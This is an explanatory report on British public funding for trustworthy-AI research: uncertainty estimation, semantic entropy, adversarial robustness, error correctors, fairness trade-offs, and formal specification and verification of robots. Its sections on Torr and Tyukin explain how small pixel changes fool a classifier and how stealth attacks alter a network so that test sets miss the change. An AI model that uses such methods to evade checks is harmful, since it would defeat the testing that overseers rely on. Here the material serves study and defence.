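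where x is the new picture, y its label, D the training data and w a set of weights. Nobody can work out this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers approximate it with a sample of networks, perhaps ten, and average their outputs.

The average alone omits useful information about whether the networks agree. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has to decide whether there is a person ahead, and two manufacturers offer models made of ten networks each. Both models average 50 per cent, but in the *unanimous* model every network outputs 50 per cent, while in the *divided* model five networks output 99 per cent and five output 1 per cent.

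Entropy, measured in bits, puts a number on the doubt in a yes-or-no prediction with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 bit at 50 per cent, the most it can be, and about 0.08 bits at either 99 or 1 per cent. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate networks leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them:

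| | Unanimous model | Divided model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average (total) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of each network | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

A very dark picture could produce the unanimous result. More training pictures would not help much, but better lighting might. The divided result suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Perhaps the picture shows a patient lying on a trolley and the training pictures showed only people standing, so some networks learned to look for a face and others for an upright shape. In that case, more training pictures of people on trolleys would help.

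The robot should slow down in both cases, and total entropy is enough to trigger that, so the distinction hardly affects its behaviour. It is more useful to the engineers, because the pictures with high disagreement are the ones most worth labelling next, and a run of them is a sign that the robot has left the conditions it was trained for.

The measure fails when all the networks make the same mistake. For example, ten networks trained in the hospital with blue ward doors might all output 99 per cent for "ward" in front of the blue linen cupboard. Total entropy is then 0.08 bits and disagreement is zero. Networks of one design, trained on one set of pictures, are rather likely to share such errors, and ten networks are a small sample of all the weights in the formula. The measure also does not reveal a bad objective, since a robot can identify a drip stand with near certainty and still clip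 it.

According to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*, Gal planned to use the fellowship to turn real uses of AI in industry into open challenges for methods like these, and the competition would yield safe and robust tools. The announcements give the total for the first five fellows, £8.5 million, but not his share.

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) is probably the nearest thing to such a challenge. It is a set of shared tests for uncertainty and robustness by researchers mainly at Google and Oxford, including Gal. It came to include a medical test, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), on an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Uncertainty estimates are useful there because a program can grade a photograph when its uncertainty is low and pass the rest to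 a doctor. The acknowledgements list computing support from Google and Intel, and funding for two of the researchers from the Rhodes Trust, Qualcomm and EPSRC. They do not mention the fellowship, so calling the benchmark its product would overstate the connection.

Gal's group later applied the idea to language models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for detecting "confabulations", answers that are both false and arbitrary. The method samples several answers to the same question from the model, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups.

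The grouping matters because one answer can be worded many ways. Suppose a nurse's program asks ten times for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult and gets ten differently worded replies that all mean four grams. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which looks like guessing, but if replies are grouped by meaning, it is zero. If the answers to another question split five, three and two between different doses, the entropy is about 1.5 bits even after grouping, and the program could withhold the answer.

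*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that semantic entropy consistently beat measures based on the model's confidence in individual words, and that it needs no retraining. Like the ten networks, semantic entropy misses errors on which all the answers agree. If a model learned a wrong dose from its training text, it will give that dose in all ten answers, and the entropy will be zero.

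### Torr and inputs designed to cause mistakes

Torr's fellowship, for which UKRI paid £3,063,356, dealt largely with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail. In its announcement, UKRI gave the example of markers on a road that could make a car's autopilot swerve into the opposite lane.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a crude classifier takes a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A score above zero means "person", and one picture of a patient scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to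 −0.5, so the classifier no longer detects a person. Someone comparing the two pictures would probably see no difference. In a picture of 100 pixels, the same method would lower the score by just 0.01.

Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over such short distances they often behave much like one. The usual defence is *adversarial training*. For each training picture, a program first searches for the small change that does most damage, and the network then trains on the damaged picture with the correct label. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that minimise

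E [ max L(w, x + δ, y) ],

where L measures the network's error, δ is the change to the picture, the maximum runs over all changes up to a chosen size, and E is the average over the training pictures.

If the search takes ten steps per picture, training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual, which helps to explain why Torr's title paired "robust" with "efficient". He planned an Oxford centre that would make deep learning "reliable, robust and deployable" on very large quantities of data. UKRI's account was written before the work began, so it includes no findings.

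Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network that resists a 1 per cent change to every pixel may still fail when someone sticks tape on the floor, which changes a few pixels a lot. The engineers have to assume in advance what an attacker can do, just as the designers of a shield have to assume how fast a patient can walk.

### Tyukin and the correction of errors

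Ivan Tyukin, a mathematician, started a £1,463,403 Acceleration Fellowship at the University of Leicester in January 2021 and took it with him to King's College London 13 months later. *Turing AI Fellowship*, UKRI's public record of the grant, lists £1,301,722 for King's. This is apparently the money that was left from the original award, so the two sums should not be added.

Tyukin wanted AI that is "certifiable", with proofs about how it will perform. He looked for theorems about systems that learn from data, while an existing doctoral centre at King's sought guarantees from explicit models.

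He and his colleagues showed that, for very large classes of problems, it is very difficult to tell a stable system from an unstable one by test accuracy alone. For example, a classifier might have to label numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high, with 0.2 and 0.8 as its two test cases. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.79 both classify the two cases correctly, but with the cut-off at 0.79, lowering the 0.8 input by slightly more than 0.01 changes its label to low.

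The project also identified what Tyukin's group call *stealth attacks*, in which the attacker changes the network instead of the input. Someone with access to the hospital robot's software might alter a small part of the network so that one chosen picture triggers a wrong response. Every picture in the hospital's test set would still give the same result as before, so rerunning the test would not reveal the change.

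To handle errors that engineers have already found, the group built *correctors*, small additions that recognise a situation in which the network went wrong and override it. A corrector for one mistake could also spoil thousands of correct answers. Tyukin's collaborator Alexander Gorban and co-authors set out the mathematical answer to this problem, a family of results called stochastic separation theorems, in a 2023 article that UKRI lists under the grant.

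1. Inside the network, each picture becomes a list of n numbers, which is a point in a space of n dimensions. Assume all the points lie in a ball of radius 1.
2. Let x be the point where the network made a known mistake. For any new point z, the corrector steps in if z · x ≥ x · x, which means that z lies at least as far out in the direction of x as x does.
3. Take one correct case, z. If x falls at random in the ball, the corrector will wrongly catch z only if x lands in a particular smaller ball, of radius at most ½. In n dimensions that smaller ball fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the larger one.
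4. With N correct cases, the chance of wrongly catching even one of them is therefore at most N/2ⁿ.

For a million correct cases and 30 dimensions, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. With ten dimensions the formula is useless, because 2¹⁰ is only 1,024. Having many dimensions, which lets an attacker hide a change in Torr's problem, makes a precise repair possible here.

Real data cluster instead of spreading evenly through a ball, and a correct case may well sit next to a mistake. The argument itself also has a difficulty, because if almost no data fall on the corrector's side of the line, the next mistake probably won't either, unless mistakes resemble one another. A corrector can therefore stop a known kind of error from recurring, but gives little protection against a new kind. According to UKRI's record of the project, "further work is needed to bridge the gap" between the theory and practice.

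### Weller and trustworthy machine learning

Adrian Weller, who held an Acceleration Fellowship at Cambridge, had the broadest idea of trust of the four. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows*, he proposed to study fairness, interpretability and robustness together in healthcare and criminal justice, and to deal with the trade-offs between these properties. UKRI's announcement gives no figure for his award, but the average in his tier was about £1.5 million.

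There are trade-offs even between measures of fairness. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The program seems fair because, in both groups, it flags 80 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend.

In the group with 50 reoffenders, the program flags 50 people and is wrong about ten of them. Those ten are 20 per cent of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the group with 20 reoffenders, it flags 20 people and is wrong about four, or 5 per cent of the 80 who would not have reoffended. Unless the program made no mistakes, a court could equalise these false-flag rates only by giving up one of the other two equalities. An instruction to "treat both groups equally" does not specify which rate to equalise.

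*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a later paper that credits the fellowship, concerns how far two systems, such as a person and a neural network, represent the world in the same way. Researchers often measure this by comparing how similar various things are to one another in each system's representations.

A nurse comparing a patient on a trolley, a patient in a bed and an empty trolley might rate the two patients as very alike, at 0.9, the two trolleys at 0.3, and the patient in bed and the empty trolley at 0.1. Inside a robot's network that has learned to sort things mainly by their wheels, the similarities for the same pairs might be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The correlation between the two lists is about −0.17, where perfect agreement would give 1. The network could still have labelled every training picture correctly, but the comparison gives engineers a reason to suspect,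 before any accident, that it will mistake an occupied trolley for furniture.

"Alignment" in that title means a match between representations, not between a machine's goals and people's intentions. Weller, who also held a post at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, credits the fellowship, the Alan Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Trust with supporting his part in the paper, so a research council and a private charity both funded the work.

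## The design of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, 2019–2021

UKRI started the TAS programme with a subject and then looked for teams to work on it, whereas Turing AI Fellows proposed their own subjects. Trust, safety and reliability were the programme's whole purpose, so its design is good evidence of what public funders wanted from such research.

### From a pitch to two calls

EPSRC found the programme's subject through Big Ideas, an exercise in which researchers and companies propose topics too large for its usual grants. EPSRC (2022) told submitters that an idea should go beyond a single research project and need several kinds of organisation to carry it out. According to EPSRC's *Big Ideas initiative*, the council turned one submission into a bid to the Strategic Priorities Fund, UKRI's fund for multidisciplinary research on government priorities, and secured £33 million.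 Most Big Ideas never receive money this way, and when one does, its author normally has to compete with other applicants for it.

EPSRC has published a two-sentence version of the pitch without naming its author, who argues that without fundamental advances in design and verification, "we will never trust these autonomous systems, be they robots or AI algorithms". That wording is broad enough to cover a superhuman agent as well as a hospital robot. But the author's stated worry was that people would not trust the machines, and this emphasis on trust lasted.

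UKRI held a one-day "town hall" meeting for interested researchers on 18 October 2019. EPSRC's *Equality Impact Assessment* for a later call lists the attendees as academics from AI and other disciplines and people from industry and government. EPSRC says the programme was developed after this meeting. However, UKRI advertised the meeting in the hub call, so it had apparently already decided the hub's budget and the programme's division into a hub and several nodes. The participants may have had more influence on the nodes' topics, which UKRI published in December.

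The hub call offered up to £11.7 million for up to four years from June 2020, according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a notice from ARPAS-UK, the drone industry's trade body. The second call offered up to £20.5 million for seven nodes, each worth about £3 million over 42 months. ResearchConnect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* lists one topic for each node: trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. Researchers from any discipline could lead a bid, but a team with a different idea of what makes a system trustworthy had to fit it under one of these headings.

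### The problem the funders wanted to solve

Ministers announced the money on 26 October 2019, eight days after the town hall, and led with care robots. The press release, which survives in SystemTek's *Care robots could revolutionise UK care system and provide staff extra support*, describes machines that might help an elderly person up after a fall, bring meals and make sure people take their medication on time. It also mentions automated personal shoppers and robots that choose mortgages. The government expected self-driving cars alone to create 320,000 jobs and bring £51 billion in economic benefits, but saw lack of public trust as an obstacle, and the programme was meant to "help tear down public trust barriers".

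UKRI (2021) made the argument more fully in a later call. It said that industry already used autonomous systems under controlled conditions, but that they might behave unexpectedly in places with more people and many more variables. This could cause serious harm, make the systems less acceptable to the public and "compromise widespread deployment" in Britain. UKRI was therefore concerned about harm both in itself and as an obstacle to adoption.

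The universities chosen to run the hub made the same case. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, from Nottingham's Horizon Digital Economy Research institute, compares autonomous systems with genetically modified crops and fracking, where public opinion had dramatic effects on an industry. In the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), the institute's director, Derek McAuley, said that the technology could benefit society "only with adoption".

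UKRI wanted autonomous systems to be adopted, but it also asked that they be "demonstrably trustworthy", work as expected and remain under meaningful oversight. For the hospital's delivery robot, this meant research that would give the hospital good grounds to buy the robot and the nurses good grounds to rely on it.

EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, Anna Angus-Smyth, came closest to the language of alignment when she hoped the programme would ensure that systems "operate in line with human values", according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. She gave this as one of several ways to reduce barriers to adoption, and did not say whose values she meant or how a machine would acquire them.

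The hub's list of sectors shows where the funders expected the research to be useful. Stuart Middleton, who helped to lead the hub's defence and security work, presented the list in early 2021 with examples of the concerns in each sector:

| Sector | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Safety of single and connected vehicles; fair access |
| Healthcare | Safe and ethical remote care, assisted living, diagnosis and surgery |
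| Industry | Safe, resilient and efficient production; keeping people out of dangerous places |
| Financial services | Fair, accountable and explainable loans, insurance and trading |
| Devices at home and at work | Data privacy; devices that people can understand and accept |
| Creative industries | Users' expectations, trust and explanations |
| Defence and security | Ethics, legality, equality and data privacy |

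Safety appears in only three of the seven rows. The other four mostly concern the risk that a system might treat people unfairly, expose their data or make decisions that nobody can explain. A bank's loan software can fail in all these ways without physically endangering anyone.

### Six nodes and a missing topic

The University of Nottingham still expected seven nodes in June 2020. UKRI announced six, which were due to start that November, but nobody had won the seventh, on responsibility. The lead universities were Bristol (functionality), Edinburgh (governance and regulation), York (resilience), Heriot-Watt (trust), Leicester (verifiability) and Lancaster (security).

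UKRI gave no reason for this, either when it announced the six or when it advertised responsibility again in February 2021. The most likely explanation is that no proposal on the topic was good enough. UKRI still had money for the topic, so it had not lost interest. In the new call, UKRI asked for ways to identify who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. It excluded work on "responsible research and innovation", the general practice of considering the social effects of research while doing it. UKRI made this distinction part of a primary criterion for judging bids, perhaps because earlier bids had confused the two.

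EPSRC's equality assessment for the responsibility call is dated 14 January 2020, but the year is probably a mistake for 2021. The 2020 date would suggest that UKRI had always planned a separate call, since it falls five weeks before the deadline for node outlines. But responsibility was still one of the seven node topics then, so a separate call would have made little sense. The assessment also says that the panel would meet virtually, which suggests it was written during the pandemic.

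UKRI replaced the single large node with up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each. The grants were to run for 30 months from 1 January 2022, ending in June 2024, soon after the other nodes, whereas a new 42-month node would have run until mid-2025. The Economic and Social Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council joined EPSRC as funders, and UKRI particularly wanted teams that included social scientists and humanities scholars.

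Official sources and press reports put the whole programme at £33 million, £33.7 million, £33.9 million or £34 million. These are probably the same budget with different rounding or small revisions. Using the £33.7 million in UKRI's responsibility call, the sums fit together as follows:

| | Plan in 2019 | After February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | £11.7 million | £11.7 million |
| Nodes | £20.5 million for seven | about £18 million for six |
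| Responsibility grants | – | up to £3 million |
| Total | £32.2 million | about £32.7 million |
| Remainder | £1.5 million | about £1 million |

The £18 million figure is based on £3 million for each of the six nodes. The University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* gives that amount for Bristol, but Edinburgh's node was worth £3.2 million, so the true total may be slightly higher. Six nodes at £3 million would leave £2.5 million of the original node budget. To offer £3 million for responsibility, UKRI needed up to £500,000 from elsewhere in the programme, and the 2019 remainder was large enough to cover it. The rest of that remainder may have paid for the monitoring and evaluation UKRI had promised, but UKRI published no breakdown.

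All these grants covered 80 per cent of full cost. If UKRI had spent the £32.2 million as planned, the universities would have had to find about £8 million on top of that.

The Strategic Priorities Fund also imposed a strict timetable. Holders of responsibility grants could not delay the start, could get extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and had to report any departure of more than 5 per cent from the year's planned spending. These terms suit a team with a fixed plan better than one whose first result might change its research question.

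### What the responsibility grants were for

UKRI listed several kinds of responsibility that researchers might study, including causal, role, liability and moral responsibility. These can fall on different people. For example, the delivery robot might learn from a month of traffic that waiting in a side corridor saves time, and a porter might then trip over it there in the dark.

The robot caused the accident by choosing to wait where it did. The facilities manager has role responsibility, because keeping corridors clear was part of the job. The hospital may be liable to compensate the porter. But perhaps nobody deserves moral blame, because the manufacturer could not have predicted the robot's habit and the manager could not have known about it. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

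One of the grants, worth more than £559,000 according to the University of Edinburgh, went to a team led by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Her project, "Making Systems Answer", combined philosophical, legal and computational work to design systems more answerable to the people who rely on them. Researchers on a second, more formal project, "Computational Agent Responsibility", wanted a definition of responsibility that philosophers could defend, programmers could implement and engineers could verify, according to the research group Autonomy and Verification. With such a definition, a robot could use its responsibilities to choose an action. For example, it might keep out of a side corridor because it has a duty not to obstruct people, even if nobody had written a rule about that corridor.

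### The hub and its instruments

The University of Southampton led the hub, with the University of Nottingham and King's College London as partners. The hub's director was Sarvapali Ramchurn, a computer scientist who later led the successor programme, Responsible AI UK. Nottingham's team included researchers in law, medicine, psychology and sociology as well as computing and engineering. King's already ran the STAI centre.

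The hub had to coordinate the nodes and act as the programme's "shop window", in Horizon's phrase, but it also funded research. Middleton describes four kinds of project, which differed in who could take part:

- *Agile* projects were for the three hub universities and their partners.
- *Integrator* projects were for the wider TAS network, including the nodes.
- *Pump-priming* projects were open to any British research organisation and worth £50,000 to £150,000 each. They could be early-career trials of an idea, basic research, exchanges or work led by a company.
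- *Grand challenges* were open to proposals from anywhere in the world. The hub, nodes and partners would choose among them, much as EPSRC does with Big Ideas, and the winning themes could shape later pump-priming calls or persuade UKRI to open new ones.

Middleton gives the pump-priming budget as up to £5 million, while King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) gives £4 million. The figures agree because Middleton's is the full cost and the other is 80 per cent of it. The £4 million was about a third of the hub's grant and would pay for 80 projects at £50,000 or 26 at £150,000, close to the 25 to 80 that the hub expected to fund.

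Pump-priming funding was the easiest way for an outsider to join the programme. A university researcher working on alignment could apply without belonging to a node, though the hub planned to set themes for the later rounds. The sums were small, and even the largest project's funding would not have paid for two students at the doctoral centres' average cost per student.

Wendy Hall, whose 2017 review had led to the doctoral centres, directed the hub's skills programme. The programme included a doctoral training network, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Companies could advertise internships to the network's students, and the hub planned industrial fellowships and a "Syllabus Lab" to write new training material.

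A separate programme dealt with the public, policymakers and the organisations that might adopt autonomous systems. The hub responded to government consultations and made a podcast, *Living with AI*, which had just over 500 downloads by February 2021.

### Partners and advisers

The hub started with more than 60 partners, and Middleton counted 78 industry partners by early 2021. Southampton named thirteen at the launch: the BBC, the government's culture department and eleven companies (AXA, BAE Systems, Boeing, IBM, JP Morgan, Microsoft Research, QinetiQ, Shell, Siemens, Thales and Unilever). Middleton says the full list also included charities, arts organisations and research bodies, but the hub gave its large corporate partners the most publicity. Most of the eleven companies were more likely to buy AI or build it into their products than to research its most general forms, although IBM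 and Microsoft did both.

The advisers included more people from outside industry and government. Marion Oswald of Northumbria Law School joined the hub's board in January 2021, according to Northumbria University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. Three of the five members of the hub's defence and security committee were academics at Southampton or King's. Another member, Hector Figueiredo of the defence company QinetiQ, also advised the security node.

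*Advisory Group and Hub Liaison*, from the security node TAS-S, lists Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Carl Landwehr of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. It also lists Robin Bloomfield, who worked at both City University and the safety consultancy Adelard. The verifiability node's outside contacts included Danit Gal, an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre had worked with Cambridge's existential risk researchers, though its interests were much wider than alignment.

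## Specification and verification research in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, 2020–2024

The six nodes started work on different aspects of trust in November 2020. They all needed specifications, because nobody can prove, test or monitor correct behaviour without stating what it is. The roadmap that Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote after the programme's September 2021 workshop sets out ten open problems. Speakers from the nodes' six fields identified the first six.

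| Problem | Field |
|---|---|
| 1. Specifying human behaviour, so that people and machines can cooperate | Resilience |
| 2. Specifying machines that adapt to people by learning from data | Trust |
| 3. Finding standards and assurance for systems whose functions change | Functionality |
| 4. Specifying systems in a way that makes them easy to verify | Verifiability |
| 5. Specifying security from a social perspective | Security |
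| 6. Establishing the real intent of a requirement and what it assumes about the environment | Governance and regulation |
| 7. Making explanations part of the design | Whole programme |
| 8. Revising specifications as systems, surroundings and trust change | Whole programme |
| 9. Coping with incomplete specifications | Whole programme |
| 10. Specifying competing demands and the behaviour of others | Whole programme |

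An incomplete specification can make an easy task look impossible. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Some programs build a controller directly from a specification and guard against the worst case. Such a program would report that no controller exists, because a wall might move and hit the robot. The program finds a controller once an engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, which people would make from common sense.

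Engineers notice this kind of gap because the program fails, whereas the missing rule about drip stands would cause no such failure.

### Why the Highway Code is hard to formalise

A first attempt at a formal version of the Highway Code's overtaking rule, Rule 163, needs one line about moving back "as soon as you can" and one about not cutting in:

□ (passed → ◇ left)

□ (moving left → gap ≥ g)

Here "passed" means the car has got past the other vehicle, "left" means it is back in the left-hand lane, and g is the smallest acceptable gap to the vehicle behind. The engineers have to choose g themselves. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second overtakes a lorry travelling at 25, and the engineers set g at 50 metres, the distance the lorry covers in two seconds. The car pulls 5 metres further ahead every second, so it stays out of the left-hand lane for ten seconds after passing. With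 a one-second gap it would stay out for five seconds, and either could be a fair reading of "as soon as you can".

In heavy traffic a fixed gap may not work. If a second lorry is 80 metres ahead of the first, and the car must also keep two seconds behind the second lorry, the car needs 50 metres behind it and 60 metres in front. Even at the lorries' speed, it would need 100 metres in total. The car would have to stay in the overtaking lane past one lorry after another, whereas many human drivers would accept a shorter gap for a few seconds. The engineers could write an exception for heavy traffic, but they would have to define when it applies.

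Under the Code, drivers should also not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car complies depends partly on what the other driver does, so engineers must assume some limit on that driver's behaviour. If a real driver exceeds this assumed limit, the safety argument no longer holds.

Other rules of the road are easier to formalise. Two contributors to the roadmap, Greg Chance and Kerstin Eder of Bristol, had worked on formal versions of driving rules that software can check automatically. But a car could pass all such checks and still drive poorly. When people are wandering across the road in a busy market square, the safest option is to wait until the way is completely clear, but that could take hours, and a human driver would creep forward. Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that specifications must weigh safety against performance and social norms, some of them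 unwritten.

### Rules for a care robot

Researchers at York and elsewhere developed a language in which lawyers, ethicists, carers and users could help write a machine's rules, because engineers are not the best people to decide every question of this kind. The language is strict enough for a computer to analyse. Its rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Each rule has the form: *when* an event happens, *then* respond within a set time, *unless* an exception applies.

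Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through the method for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta. The Resilience node helped to fund the work. The people consulted start with a principle, such as respect for autonomy. They then choose something the robot can detect that will stand in for the principle, in this case whether the person agrees to a call for help, and write a rule around it. Two of ALMI's rules, in plain English, are:

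- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

Each rule looks sensible, but they conflict. Suppose the person falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot must not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03. (In the text of the paper the ban lasts three minutes, and in its table of rules four. The rules conflict either way.)

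Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If an alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then has until at least 12:02 to call, and the ban ends at 12:01. The change still relies on the robot responding promptly to alarms. If the alarm had sounded at 11:58:30 and the robot had not yet called when the person fell, it would have to call by 12:00:30 but would be banned from calling until 12:01.

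The rule about falls has a more serious fault. It stops the robot from calling for help unless the person agrees, which an unconscious person, who most needs help, cannot do. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to check this, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a reply. If a responsive person refuses help, the ban ends after a minute, but the revised rule does not then require the robot to call or to ask again.

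Software can find many of these faults. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate the rules into logic and use a solver to search for a sequence of events that satisfies all of them. If none exists, the solver's proof shows which rules cause the problem, and the program explains this in non-technical terms. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. The software found 62 problems: conflicts, redundant rules, rules that stopped the system from doing its job, and sets of rules too weak to prevent a known harm.

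That is a high rate for rules that specialists had written carefully, and it is a good reason to check such rules automatically. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) had already given SLEEC rules a precise logical form that ordinary solvers can process, while warning that the whole system still needs an ethical review. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor that highlights the cause of a problem for the rule writer.

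The software can report that a set of rules is too weak only if somebody has listed the harms to prevent. If nobody listed harms involving drip stands, it cannot detect that the rules fail to prevent them. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem by quoting Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for every conceivable circumstance. They call for a formal way to decide when a set of rules is sufficient. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules govern how a system responds to particular situations and do not set its overall objectives.

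Once the rules are consistent, engineers still have to show that the robot follows them. In one design for ALMI, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot continue its current task before dealing with an emergency. A model checker compared this design with the original rule about falls and produced a sequence of events that broke the rule. The robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls. Three minutes pass before it abandons the task and two more before it obtains the person's agreement, so it calls after five minutes instead of four. Testers might have missed the fault, because it appears only when a fall coincides with a particular errand.

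### Combining proof, model checking, testing and monitoring

The Verifiability node dealt with whole machines, whose parts need different kinds of check. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) argue that verification should cover "beneficiality", or whether a system's decisions serve its user, as well as reliability. They give the example of the robot in *The Terminator*, since people are better off if a machine that means to hurt them is unreliable. This is close to alignment researchers' concern with a system's goals, although the node mainly studied systems whose goals and decisions engineers could write down.

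One of the node's case studies was a firefighting drone. The following version, with invented figures, shows why no single method was enough:

| Method | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The flight controller keeps the drone at least 3 metres from a building if the wind is below 10 metres per second and the position error is below 1 metre | Whether the wind and the position error stay within those limits |
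| Model checking | The planner never orders a descent when the camera reports people below | Whether the camera detects everyone |
| Testing | The position error stayed below 1 metre on 3,000 trial flights | Flights in conditions unlike the trials |
| Runtime monitoring | A program measures the wind and orders a retreat when it gets close to the limit | Whether the drone still has time to retreat |

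Each method can support an assumption that another one needs. The proof about distance assumes that the position error is small, for which the test flights provide evidence, and that the wind is moderate, which the monitor checks during the flight. If all 3,000 flights succeeded, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the position system fails on fewer than about one flight in 1,000, provided that future flights resemble the trials. Because the combined argument is no stronger than its weakest part, the result for the whole drone would also be statistical, despite including a proof.

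Terms also have to mean the same thing across methods. One model might define "near" as 3 metres and another as 5, or one might represent time in steps and another as continuous. Their results could then be incompatible even if each was correct. Much of the node's early work addressed this problem. Its researchers used a mathematical framework called Unifying Theories of Programming to relate the different kinds of model, and implemented it in the theorem prover Isabelle. They also combined several models of a robot that helps people to dress.

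By 2022, Mousavi and colleagues had reported new languages for describing what a robot should do and where it can work, an algorithm that looks for anomalies while a system runs, and formal checks of driving rules and ethical concerns. Their long-term aim was a "verified autonomy store", from which a developer could download a robot component together with its models and the evidence that it works. The store would check each component on submission and after every update. This would save money, because a hospital's supplier could reuse evidence instead of paying for every check again. The store was still an aspiration when the report appeared, less than two years into the node's work.

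### When a robot only usually succeeds

Ordinary model checking answers yes or no, which is too strict for a machine that sometimes fails. Suppose the hospital robot has to board a lift. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90. With probability 0.09 the doors start to close, so the robot backs out and tries again. With probability 0.01 it hits the doors and causes damage. The hospital can accept a 1.5 per cent chance of damage per journey, a requirement that engineers write as

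P≤0.015 [F damage],

where F means "eventually".

A probabilistic model checker works out the chance of damage over all possible sequences of attempts. Let P be the chance that a journey ends in damage. The robot either causes damage on the first attempt or ends up where it started, with the same chance P ahead of it. So

P = 0.01 + 0.09P, which gives P = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

The robot meets the requirement. The repeated attempts add little to the risk, because most attempts succeed.

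That calculation contains no mistake, but it treats 0.01 as exact when the engineers can only have estimated it. Suppose their evidence shows only that the figure lies between 0.005 and 0.02, and the chance of a repeat stays at 0.09. The chance of damage then lies between 0.005/0.91 and 0.02/0.91, or about 0.5 to 2.2 per cent. The upper end exceeds the limit, so the guarantee fails.

More testing would help, though perhaps less than a hospital might hope. To meet the limit, the chance of damage on each attempt must be below 0.015 × 0.91, or about 0.0137. To be 95 per cent confident of that from tests alone, engineers would need about 220 attempts in a row without damage. A robot whose true chance of damage is 0.01 per attempt meets the limit, but would have only about an 11 per cent chance of completing 220 attempts without any.

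### Learning failure rates during a mission

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to calculate such ranges while a robot works and to let it change its plans accordingly. Radu Calinescu, whose SLEEC research had support from the Resilience node, was one of the six researchers. The node probably does not deserve all the credit, because researchers in a £44.5 million British programme on robots in extreme environments had already worked on related problems.

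The study's robot is an underwater vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet if marine growth hides the surface. Cleaning may succeed, fail harmlessly or damage the robot or the chain. After a harmless failure, the robot can try again or skip that chain. It must keep the probability of mission failure to 5 per cent or less and stay within its remaining energy. Among the plans that satisfy both conditions, it chooses one that cleans the most chains.

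The robot's model uses rates per unit of time instead of probabilities per attempt, and the method estimates common and rare events differently. Harmless cleaning failures are common enough to count. The estimated failure rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t),

where λ₀ is the engineers' initial estimate, t₀ is the number of hours of observation they think that estimate is worth, and n is the number of failures in t hours of work. Suppose the experts disagree and give initial estimates from 0.1 to 0.3 failures an hour, which they treat as worth ten hours of observation. If the robot then fails four times in ten hours, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.35. After 90 hours and 36 failures it is 0.37 to 0.39. The experts were too optimistic, and the data gradually corrected them.

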